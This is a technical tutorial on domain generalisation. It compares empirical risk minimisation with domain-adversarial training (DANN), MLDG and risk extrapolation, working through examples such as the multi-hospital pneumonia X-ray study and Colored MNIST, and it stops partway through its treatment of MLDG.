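# Domain-adversarial training, MLDG and risk extrapolation compared with empirical risk minimisation under distribution shift

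## Learning from several domains to predict in a new one

Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or drawing styles, to predict well on data from a new one. The default approach, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training data and minimises the average error. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) and risk extrapolation (REx) each change that objective to try to improve predictions on the new source.

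A model trained on X-rays from more than one hospital system can still perform worse at a new one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. AUC is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

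Part of the 0.931 reflects which hospital the X-rays came from rather than what they show of the lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so a rule that ranks patients only by hospital scores 0.861 on the pooled data. A network can apply that rule because X-rays contain clues to their origin, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital system, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two. The rule can't distinguish between patients from the same system, and within a single system the pneumonia model scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

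To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the two systems. With equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the two training systems and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data contain only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough. The model trained on both systems still did better in Indiana than the models trained on either one alone, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, though the confidence intervals overlap. These results therefore give no reason to reject pooling.

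Much larger models still have this problem. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, examined 20 pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue, and found robustness deficits in all of them. BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the study, reported in June 2026 that the hospital of origin can be predicted from these models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal because of the hospital it came from.

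### Domains, risks and the ERM objective

A domain is one source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P_e(X,Y)$. The $e$ stands for "environment", the term some papers use instead of "domain". The formal definition in the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) requires only that these joint distributions differ between domains. Two hospitals therefore count as two domains if their scanners or patients differ. The survey gives the example of a model that learns to recognise objects from sketches, cartoons and paintings and then has to recognise them in photographs.

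Suppose there are $m$ training domains, and domain $e$ supplies $n_e$ labelled examples. The model is a function $f$ from inputs to predictions. We can split it into two parts, $f = w \circ \phi$, as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) does. The function $\phi$ turns an input into a list of numbers, or features, called its representation. The classifier $w$ turns the representation into a prediction. In a neural network, $w$ is often the last layer.

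A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction against the true label. The risk of a model on a domain is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, but the average loss on the examples from domain $e$, written $\hat R_e(f)$, estimates it. With $n$ examples in all, ERM solves

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f(x_i^e),y_i^e\big) \;=\; \min_f \; \sum_{e=1}^{m}\frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R_e(f).$$

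The weakness of this objective is that it depends only on the weighted sum on the right-hand side, so a model that is excellent in one domain and poor in another can score the same as a model that is decent in both. Apart from the sizes of the domains, the objective does not take into account which example came from which domain.

What one actually wants is low risk somewhere else. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the paper that introduced REx, write the goal as a worst case over a set $\mathcal{F}$ of domains that might turn up:

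$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{F}} R_e(f).$$

A less strict version, which Wang and colleagues also describe, treats domains as random draws from a distribution over domains and requires low average risk. Under either version, no model can do well on arbitrary new domains. Each method therefore has to assume something about how the new domain resembles the old ones, and the methods differ mostly in what they assume.

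### Which data a method may use

Domain adaptation is an older and easier problem than domain generalisation. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled data from a source domain and data, usually unlabelled, from the target domain where the model will be used. In domain generalisation, the learner has labelled data from several training domains but no data from the test domain. The practical reason for accepting the harder problem, given by Hua and Zhou (2026) in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, is that no one can collect data from a hospital, scanner or staining protocol that does not exist yet.

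In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) designed DANN for domain adaptation, which is easier than domain generalisation because an unlabelled target sample is available alongside the labelled source sample. Training can then push the target features towards the source features. In domain generalisation benchmarks, DANN runs without the target sample. It can still make the features of the training domains resemble one another, but those of the test domain will match them only by luck or under further assumptions. The good adaptation results that Ganin and colleagues reported are therefore weak evidence about generalisation. By contrast, Li, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generalize*, designed MLDG for models that must work immediately in a new domain, with no update after training. For REx, Krueger and colleagues likewise assume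 no test-domain data, labelled or unlabelled.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and spurious features

Any joint distribution factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and either factor can change between domains. Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ does not. For example, sketches and photographs of dogs have very different pixels, but a person would call both dogs. Under concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction in a different domain. Real shifts can combine the two.

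If only $P(X)$ changes, a model that has learned $P(Y\mid X)$ correctly for every input is right in every domain, and ERM fails mainly where training data are sparse or the model is too small to fit $P(Y\mid X)$ across all inputs. Under concept shift, more data from the same training domains will not help, because ERM converges to a $P(Y\mid X)$ pooled across those domains, which is wrong in the new one.

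Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that how often concept shift occurs depends on where the labels come from. When people label pictures by looking at them, the picture largely determines the label, so $P(Y\mid X)$ tends to be stable. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ERM to have a good chance of working in such tasks. When the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the label does not come from the picture, so the relation between the two can vary more.

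A spurious feature predicts the label in the training domains, but its relation to the label can change in a new domain. Arjovsky and colleagues use the common example of a classifier for cows and camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, say 80% in one country and 90% in another, and the model learns to use green to predict "cow". It then fails on a cow on a beach. In the pneumonia study, the marks of the hospital were the spurious feature.

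### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues based a small artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, on this story, and most later work on the subject uses it in some form. They built it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, as follows.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
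3. Choose a colour that agrees with the final label (red for 1, green for 0) with a probability that depends on the domain: 80% in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain.

Because of the noise in the second step, even a model that reads every digit perfectly and ignores colour is wrong on a quarter of the images in every domain. The accuracy of a model that uses only colour equals the fraction of images on which colour and label agree.

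| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Perfect reading of shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ERM uses only the average of the first two columns. With training domains of equal size, colour is 85% accurate and shape 75%, so ERM relies on colour. Combining the two cues does not improve accuracy in this dataset. Colour is right and shape wrong on 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of all training images, while shape is right and colour wrong on 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. When the cues disagree, colour is therefore right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate predictor for the pooled data gives the same answers as colour alone. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two binary inputs, one for shape and one for colour, and reaches the same conclusion, with the ERM solution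 wrong 90% of the time once the colour relation flips.

In the original experiment, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain, so the network relied mostly on colour. The same kind of network trained on greyscale copies of the images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, near the 75% ceiling.

The shift here is mainly concept shift. A red 7 has label 1 with a probability of about 92% in the first training domain, 96% in the second and 25% in the test domain, so the most likely label for the same picture changes. The inputs also shift a little, because red makes up 65%, 70% and 30% of the high digits in the three domains. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs a contrasting version in which selective sampling ties colour to the label while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed, which shows that a misleading colour does not by itself imply concept shift.

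Colored MNIST is a deliberately extreme case. Without the 25% label noise, shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM would be much less likely to favour colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that it also differs from the other six image datasets in their benchmark, where the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label belongs to which image. A method could therefore do well on one kind of dataset and bring no improvement on the other.

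Something like the colour rule does occur in real data. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) took tissue slides from two medical centres for each of four cancer tasks and varied the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training data from zero to perfect. They kept the number of training slides fixed, and centre and diagnosis were always unrelated in the test slides. As the training correlation grew, accuracy fell across six pathology foundation models, although two of them held up well on one breast-cancer dataset. ComBat, a common statistical correction that removes each centre's typical offset and scale from the features, lowered the study's combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations.

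### What each method holds constant

If some relations change between domains and others do not, a training method can favour whatever stays the same. DANN makes the distribution of features similar across domains by training $\phi$ until a second classifier cannot predict which domain a representation came from. MLDG favours update directions that reduce the loss both on some of the training domains and on others held out at that step. REx favours predictors whose risk is equal across the training domains. The shape rule meets this condition (25% errors in both), but the colour rule does not (20% and 10%).

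Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, is one of two further methods that appear in nearly every comparison. It seeks a representation $\phi$ for which the same classifier $w$ is optimal in every training domain. Colour fails this test because a red image has label 1 with 80% probability in one domain and 90% in the other, whereas an image of a high digit has label 1 with 75% probability in both. A model that passes is called an invariant predictor. Its features must relate to the label in the same way in every training domain, but their distribution can differ, so a feature may be common in one domain and rare in another.

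Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises $\max_e \hat R_e(f)$, the risk of the worst training domain, instead of the average risk. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that it needs strong regularisation to help large networks, because a network that fits all its training data perfectly has no error left to reduce in any group. It has a more basic problem on Colored MNIST, where the colour rule is 80% accurate even in its worse training domain and so still beats the digit-shape rule, which is 75% accurate.

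To compare such methods without needing data from a new hospital, researchers use leave-one-domain-out testing. They hide one domain of a dataset, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the hidden one, repeating this until every domain has been hidden once. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used this procedure and found carefully tuned ERM hard to beat.

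## How domain-adversarial neural networks work

DANN is based on a domain adaptation theorem that bounds a classifier's risk on the target domain. One term in the bound measures how well another classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs, and DANN trains its features to keep that term small.

### The Ben-David bound

To compare two domains we need a distance between their input distributions. The obvious choice is to look for the set of inputs whose probability differs most between them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out two problems with it. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences on sets that no classifier under consideration could single out. They therefore allow only sets that some classifier $h$ from a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all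 linear classifiers, marks out by answering 1. The result is the H-divergence:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(P_S,P_T) = 2\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P_S}[h(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim P_T}[h(x)=1]\Big|.$$

The divergence ranges from 0 to 2. If some classifier in the class outputs 1 on 95% of source inputs and on 5% of target inputs, it is at least 1.8.

The bound needs a somewhat larger class, because its proof looks at the inputs on which two classifiers disagree. For every pair $h,h'$ in $\mathcal{H}$, the class $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ contains the function that equals 1 where $h$ and $h'$ differ and 0 elsewhere. Let $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ be the fractions of source and target inputs that $h$ gets wrong, and let $U_S$ and $U_T$ be unlabelled samples of $m'$ inputs from each domain. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of these samples, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

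$$R_T(h)\;\le\; R_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(U_S,U_T)+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\beta,$$

$$\beta=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_S(h')+R_T(h')\big].$$

Ordinary training lowers the source risk $R_S(h)$. Estimating this risk from labelled examples adds a sampling term, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. The divergence $\hat d$ needs only unlabelled inputs. The square-root term allows for error in estimating this divergence. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. The last term, $\beta$, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Estimating $\beta$ requires target labels, and if it is large, no classifier in the class does well on both domains.

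To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\beta$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence, and they disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

The bound gives no useful numerical limit on the risk of a large neural network. When $d$ and $m'$ are both one million, the square-root term alone is more than 20, while a risk cannot exceed 1. The bound was useful for DANN as a guide to what training should reduce.

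### Measuring divergence with a domain classifier

Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. Its divergence between two samples of equal size then follows from a classification exercise: label every source input 0 and every target input 1, and find the lowest error $e$ that a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach in telling them apart. The divergence is

$$\hat d = 2(1-2e).$$

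An error of 0.05 gives 1.8, an error of 0.25 gives 1, and an error of 0.5, the same as guessing, gives 0. The network that distinguished Mount Sinai X-rays from NIH ones with over 99.9% accuracy would score almost 2.

In practice, $e$ comes from the classifier that training finds, because finding the best one is intractable even for linear classifiers. The resulting divergence estimate is called the proxy A-distance. It can understate the divergence because a better classifier may exist, so substituting it into the bound does not give a valid limit on the target risk.

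The formula appeared in 2006 in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. They applied it to a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, which they trained on Wall Street Journal text and tested on biomedical abstracts, using three representations of the words. Structural correspondence learning, the last in the table, describes features by how often they occur together with "pivot" features common in both domains.

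| Representation | Training loss | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 million features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning, 200 dimensions | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection made the domains hard to distinguish, but it also lost the information about grammar, and the error more than doubled. A low divergence helps only if the features still predict the label. The comparison covers three representations on one task, so it illustrates the bound but doesn't test it. In the same paper, Ben-David and colleagues proposed training directly for both low divergence and accurate label prediction, as DANN later did.

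### Three networks and a reversed gradient

DANN keeps the feature extractor $\phi$ and the classifier $w$ of an ordinary network and adds a domain classifier $c$. The domain classifier receives $\phi(x)$ and outputs the probability that $x$ came from the target domain. Write $\theta_\phi$, $\theta_w$ and $\theta_c$ for the parameters of the three parts, $L_y^i$ for the label loss on example $i$ and $L_d^i$ for the domain loss. With $n$ source and $n'$ target examples, Ganin and colleagues define

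$$E(\theta_\phi,\theta_w,\theta_c)=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}L_y^i(\theta_\phi,\theta_w)-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}L_d^i(\theta_\phi,\theta_c)+\frac1{n'}\sum_{i\in T}L_d^i(\theta_\phi,\theta_c)\right).$$

Only source examples enter the label loss, since only they have labels. All examples enter the domain loss.

The aim is a saddle point, where $\theta_\phi$ and $\theta_w$ minimise $E$ while $\theta_c$ maximises it:

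$$(\hat\theta_\phi,\hat\theta_w)=\arg\min_{\theta_\phi,\theta_w}E(\theta_\phi,\theta_w,\hat\theta_c),\qquad \hat\theta_c=\arg\max_{\theta_c}E(\hat\theta_\phi,\hat\theta_w,\theta_c).$$

Because the domain loss has a minus sign, maximising $E$ over $\theta_c$ makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising $E$ over $\theta_\phi$ produces features on which even that classifier does badly. With learning rate $\mu$, one training step is

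$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_\phi &\leftarrow \theta_\phi-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_\phi}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_\phi}\right),\\
\theta_w &\leftarrow \theta_w-\mu\,\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_w},\\
\theta_c &\leftarrow \theta_c-\mu\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_c}.
\end{aligned}$$

The label predictor and the domain classifier each use gradient descent to reduce their own loss. The feature extractor's updates aim to reduce the label loss but increase the domain loss. If a weight in $\phi$ has a label gradient of 0.2 and a domain gradient of 0.5, its combined gradient is $0.2 - 0.5\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$ this is 0.15, and the weight still moves in the direction that reduces the label loss, but with $\lambda=1$ it is −0.3 and the weight moves in the opposite direction.

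Standard software adds the gradients from two branches of a network, whereas this update subtracts one from the other. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer between $\phi$ and $c$. On the forward pass the layer leaves its input unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\lambda(z)=z,\qquad \frac{d\mathcal{R}_\lambda}{dz}=-\lambda I.$$

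No real function has both properties, but a software layer can be programmed to have them. Ordinary gradient descent on the plain sum of label loss and domain loss then performs all three updates. The later journal paper prints a minus sign before the domain loss in this sum, which would cancel the reversal; the plus sign in the 2014 paper is correct. After training, the domain classifier is no longer needed, and the model predicts with $w(\phi(x))$.

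The link to the bound holds only if the domain classifier is flexible enough to represent the disagreement between any two label predictors. Ganin and Lempitsky show that the best such domain classifier then gives an upper bound on the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ divergence of the features. In most of their experiments, the domain classifier had three fully connected layers, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

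A more serious gap is that no part of the objective keeps $\beta$ small. The theorem treats the representation as fixed, but DANN changes it during training, and $\beta$ changes with it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that alignment can reduce the divergence while raising the error of the best joint classifier.

In Colored MNIST, red and green each make up about half of the images in every domain, so a representation that keeps only colour has a divergence of about 0. Its risk is 15% on the pooled training domains and 90% on the test domain. Reversing the colour rule gives errors of 85% and 10%, so even the best fixed rule based on colour has a combined error of 0.95. A representation that keeps only shape also has a divergence of about 0, but its training risk is 25%, so DANN's objective favours colour over shape, as ERM's does.

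### The weight λ and unstable training

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much label accuracy training may give up for features that hide the domain. At $\lambda=0$ the feature extractor trains as in ERM on the source. Ganin and colleagues raised it gradually in their image experiments. With $p$ as the fraction of training completed, they used

$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+\exp(-10p)}-1.$$

$\lambda$ starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. Early on, the domain classifier is close to random and its gradient is mostly noise, so a small $\lambda$ limits the effect of that noise on the features. The schedule applies only to the feature extractor. The domain classifier trains at full weight throughout so that it learns as fast as the label predictor. If it learns too slowly, it can misclassify domains even when the features are not domain-invariant. A domain classification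 error of 90% would not show invariance either, since swapping the classifier's two answers would make it right 90% of the time.

Searching for a saddle point is also less stable than minimising a loss. A two-number example shows why. Let $x$ stand for the feature extractor and $y$ for the domain classifier, with

$$E(x,y)=\tfrac a2x^2+xy-\tfrac a2y^2,$$

where $x$ moves down $E$ and $y$ moves up. The saddle point is at zero. Each step multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{(1-\mu a)^2+\mu^2}$, so the pair approaches the saddle only if $\mu<2a/(1+a^2)$. For $a=0.1$ the limit is about 0.2, and above it the pair spirals outwards. Without the product $xy$, which ties the two together, the limit would be 20.

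Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, proved a result of this kind for the full method. They treat the feature extractor and the two classifiers as three players in a game, each with its own loss, and look for a point where none can lower its loss by slightly changing its own parameters. Near a suitable point of this kind, training in infinitely small steps converges. Gradient descent takes finite steps, so it is guaranteed to converge only if the learning rate stays below a limit. Acuna and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta solvers, which evaluate gradients at several points before each step and so follow the continuous path more closely. The solvers improved the results of then state-of-the-art adversarial methods by up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations.

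Other remedies address the size of the gradient. A single outlier can send a very large gradient back through the reversal layer, and *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) describes clipping the gradient to prevent this. Early in training, the reversed gradient can also become weak because the domain classifier separates the domains easily. Training the features on the domain loss with swapped domain labels gives a stronger gradient. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports that this steadied training in some early experiments, but Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement.

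### The original experiments

Ganin and colleagues gave DANN unlabelled data from the target domain in every experiment in their paper. The simplest experiment used two interlocking half-moons of points in a plane, one for each class. They drew 300 labelled source points, then made the target data by drawing 300 more, rotating them by 35° and removing their labels. A network with 15 hidden units fitted the source points but misclassified some of the rotated ones. With the adversarial gradient, the same architecture classified both sets perfectly, and its features for the rotated points were spread evenly among those for the source points.

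The benefit was much smaller on real text. The Amazon data contain reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and the task is to classify each review as favourable or unfavourable. Each of the 12 source–target pairs had 2,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled reviews. DANN beat the same network without the adversarial term on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Its average accuracy was 76.3%, against 76.1% for the plain network and 76.0% for a linear support vector machine. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that DANN was better than the plain network, which is at most suggestive evidence.

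Ganin and colleagues repeated the comparison on features from marginalised stacked denoising autoencoders (mSDA), a method that learns to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies. Average accuracy rose to 80.3% for the plain network and 81.3% for DANN, so the new features helped far more than the adversarial term did. Target accuracy improved even though the mSDA features had a higher proxy A-distance than the raw data, meaning the domains were easier to distinguish. Adding DANN reduced the distance again. The divergence is only one term in the bound, and here it was a poor predictor of which features would transfer.

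The results on images were stronger. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs, and SVHN contains street photographs of house numbers. The synthetic numbers dataset has about 500,000 images rendered with computer fonts. For traffic signs, the source was 100,000 synthetic images in 43 classes, and the target was GTSRB, a collection of real photographs. The last column gives the share of the gap that DANN closed between training on source data alone and training on labelled target data.

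| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

In all four cases the images look different across domains but the digits and signs keep their meaning, so a single classifier can do well on both domains and $\beta$ can be small. However, a small $\beta$ is not enough for DANN to succeed. From MNIST to SVHN, the reverse of the third row, a network trained only on the source scored about 25%, and DANN did not improve on it. Ganin and colleagues suggest that this is because a network trained on MNIST separates the two domains strongly in its features, while one trained on the more varied SVHN images mixes them much more from the start.

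The last classification test used Office, a set of photographs of objects in 31 categories from three sources: Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. The researchers started from AlexNet, already trained on the large ImageNet collection. DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% for transfer from Amazon to webcam images. The gains were small between the two camera sources, which resemble each other more, from 96.1% to 96.4% (SLR to webcam) and from 97.8% to 99.2% (webcam to SLR). Training used all the target-domain images, including the test images, without their labels.

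### Using DANN without the target domain

To use DANN for domain generalisation, one replaces the two-way domain classifier with one that has an output for each of the $m$ training domains. Let $c_e(z)$ be the probability it gives to domain $e$ for features $z$. With the domains weighted equally, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\phi,w}\max_c\;\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\Big(\hat R_e(w\circ\phi)-\lambda\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{x\sim P_e}\big[-\log c_e(\phi(x))\big]\Big).$$

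Every training domain now has labels, so all of them contribute to the label loss. The best domain classifier has an expected loss of $\log m - I(e;\phi(X))$, where $I$ is the mutual information between domain and features, a measure of how much the features reveal about the domain. Raising this loss lowers the mutual information, which reaches zero exactly when the features have the same distribution in all training domains. With three domains and zero mutual information, the classifier is right a third of the time and its loss is $\log 3$, about 1.10.

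This version reduces the divergence among the training hospitals, but the bound for a new hospital depends on the divergence between the training hospitals and the new one. Without data from the new hospital, training can neither estimate nor lower that divergence. For example, suppose a feature responds to a mark that appears on X-rays only in the new hospital. The feature is constant across the training data, so the domain classifier can't use it to tell the training hospitals apart, and no gradient removes it.

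This gap would close if the inputs of the new domain were a mixture of those of the training domains, for example 30% from one and 70% from another. If the features have the same distribution in each training domain, they have that distribution in any mixture too, and the divergence of the features is zero. A hospital with a new kind of scanner does not meet this assumption. The match is imperfect even among the training domains. *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) argues that alignment can reduce the shift but not remove it, and that examples far from the centre of their class remain the most likely to be misclassified.

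### Class-conditional DANN

Matching the overall distribution of features across domains can penalise useful features when some classes are more common in one domain than in another. A feature that equals 1 exactly when the patient has pneumonia would be ideal for diagnosis, but it would equal 1 for 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Plain DANN would penalise this feature because it makes the H-divergence at least 0.656.

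Class-conditional DANN instead matches the distribution of features within each class, $P_e(\phi(X)\mid Y=y)$, across domains. One way to do this is to give the domain classifier the label along with the features. The classifier can then use differences in class frequency from the label alone, so the reversed gradient removes only the domain information that the features add to the label. The perfect pneumonia feature is not penalised, since in both hospitals it is always 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest.

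A second reason to take account of classes is the objection, reported in the survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), that a single domain classifier aligns the domains as wholes and ignores the clusters inside them. If each domain is half cats and half dogs, the overall distributions can match perfectly even when the cats of one domain are aligned with the dogs of the other. Conditioning on the class prevents this. In domain adaptation, that would require guessing the missing target labels, but in domain generalisation every training example is labelled.

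The method still does not guarantee that the same feature should lead to the same prediction everywhere. For example, a feature might appear in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients at both hospitals, which meets the class-conditional requirement. Yet by Bayes' rule, a patient with the feature has about an 80% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 9% at NIH. The classifier on top of the features would need to account for how common the disease is in the new hospital.

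### CORAL and MMD

Two related methods match feature distributions without a domain classifier. CORAL, in the form that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, adds a penalty on differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, compares means after a kernel function has mapped the features into a much larger space. For features $z,z'$ drawn independently from one domain and $u,u'$ from another, with kernel $k$, its square is

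$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)].$$

With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical, whereas CORAL's penalty can be zero for distributions that have the same mean and covariance but different shapes. Both methods minimise a sum of losses, so they avoid the instability of a saddle point, but like DANN they depend on the domains present in training. In Ganin and colleagues' Office tests, DANN scored 73.0% from Amazon to webcam, against 68.5% for an earlier adaptation method based on this kind of kernel matching. On the two easier pairs, the methods were within half a percentage point of each other.

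## How meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) works

MLDG changes how each training update is computed, whereas DANN constrains the network's features. At every step, MLDG holds out some of the training domains, makes a trial update on the others, and measures how well the updated network performs on the held-out domains. The method adds no parameters and works with any architecture trained by gradient descent. Li and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards.

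### One training step

Let $\theta$ be all the parameters of the network. Suppose the training domains are photographs, art paintings and cartoons, and the test domain is sketches. One training step goes as follows.

1. Split the training domains at random into meta-train domains, say photographs and cartoons, and meta-test domains, here art paintings.
2. Compute the average loss on the meta-train domains, $F(\theta)$, and its gradient $F'(\theta)$.
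3. Take a virtual step of size $\alpha$ to new parameters $\theta'=\theta-\alpha F'(\theta)$.
4. Compute the average loss on the meta-test domains at the new parameters, $G(\theta')$.
5. Return to the original $\theta$ and change it by gradient descent on the sum of the two losses.

The next step draws a new split, so every training domain serves in both roles over time. The sketches play no part until the final test. Written as one objective, the procedure is

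$$\min_\theta\;F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha F'(\theta)\big).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the meta-test loss counts, and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the Ben-David bound.

MLDG adapts model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a 2017 method for learning new tasks from a few examples. MAML also takes a virtual step and measures the loss after it, but it uses data from the same task for both, which prepares the model for fine-tuning on a few examples of a new task. MLDG takes the virtual step on some domains and measures the loss on different ones, because its user will have no examples from the new domain.

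Holding out a training domain to simulate a new one helps only if the training domains differ from each other in ways similar to how the new domain differs from them. In their survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024) name a lack of diversity in the training tasks as one of the main problems with the approach. With three training domains, there are only three ways to hold one out, and none of them simulates a hospital whose scanner differs from those in all three.

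### Why MLDG rewards gradients that agree

For a small $\alpha$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the second term of the objective:

$$G\big(\theta-\alpha F'(\theta)\big)\approx G(\theta)-\alpha\,F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta).$$

Substituting this gives

$$\min_\theta\;F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta).$$

The first two terms are the losses on all the training domains, much as in ERM. The third term, which ERM lacks, lowers the objective when the two gradients have a large dot product. This happens when a change that reduces the loss on one group of domains also reduces it on the other.

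Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, the meta-train gradient is $(1,2)$ and the meta-test gradient is $(1,-2)$. The gradients' dot product is $1-4=-3$, so the virtual step raises the held-out loss by about 0.3. Lowering the first parameter reduces the loss on both groups of domains, but the gradients have opposite signs for the second parameter, which has the larger effect. If both gradients are $(1,0)$, the dot product is 1 and the virtual step lowers the held-out loss by about 0.1. ERM uses only the sum of the gradients, which is $(2,0)$ in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

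The dot product also grows with the length of the gradients, so the third term rewards long gradients as well as aligned ones. Li and colleagues therefore tried a variant, MLDG-GC, that divides the dot product by the two lengths, leaving the cosine of the angle between the gradients. A second variant, MLDG-GN, replaces the meta-test loss with the squared length of its gradient after the virtual step, on the reasoning that a good solution should need no further change to fit the held-out domains. Since a gradient can also be short at a bad solution, MLDG-GN has to start from a network already trained on the pooled data.

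If the gradient is zero in every training domain, the virtual step leaves the parameters unchanged and the gradient of the whole MLDG objective is also zero. A large network that fits all its training data almost perfectly ends up close to such a point. MLDG can then influence which of many such points training reaches, but it provides no gradient to move the parameters away from one.

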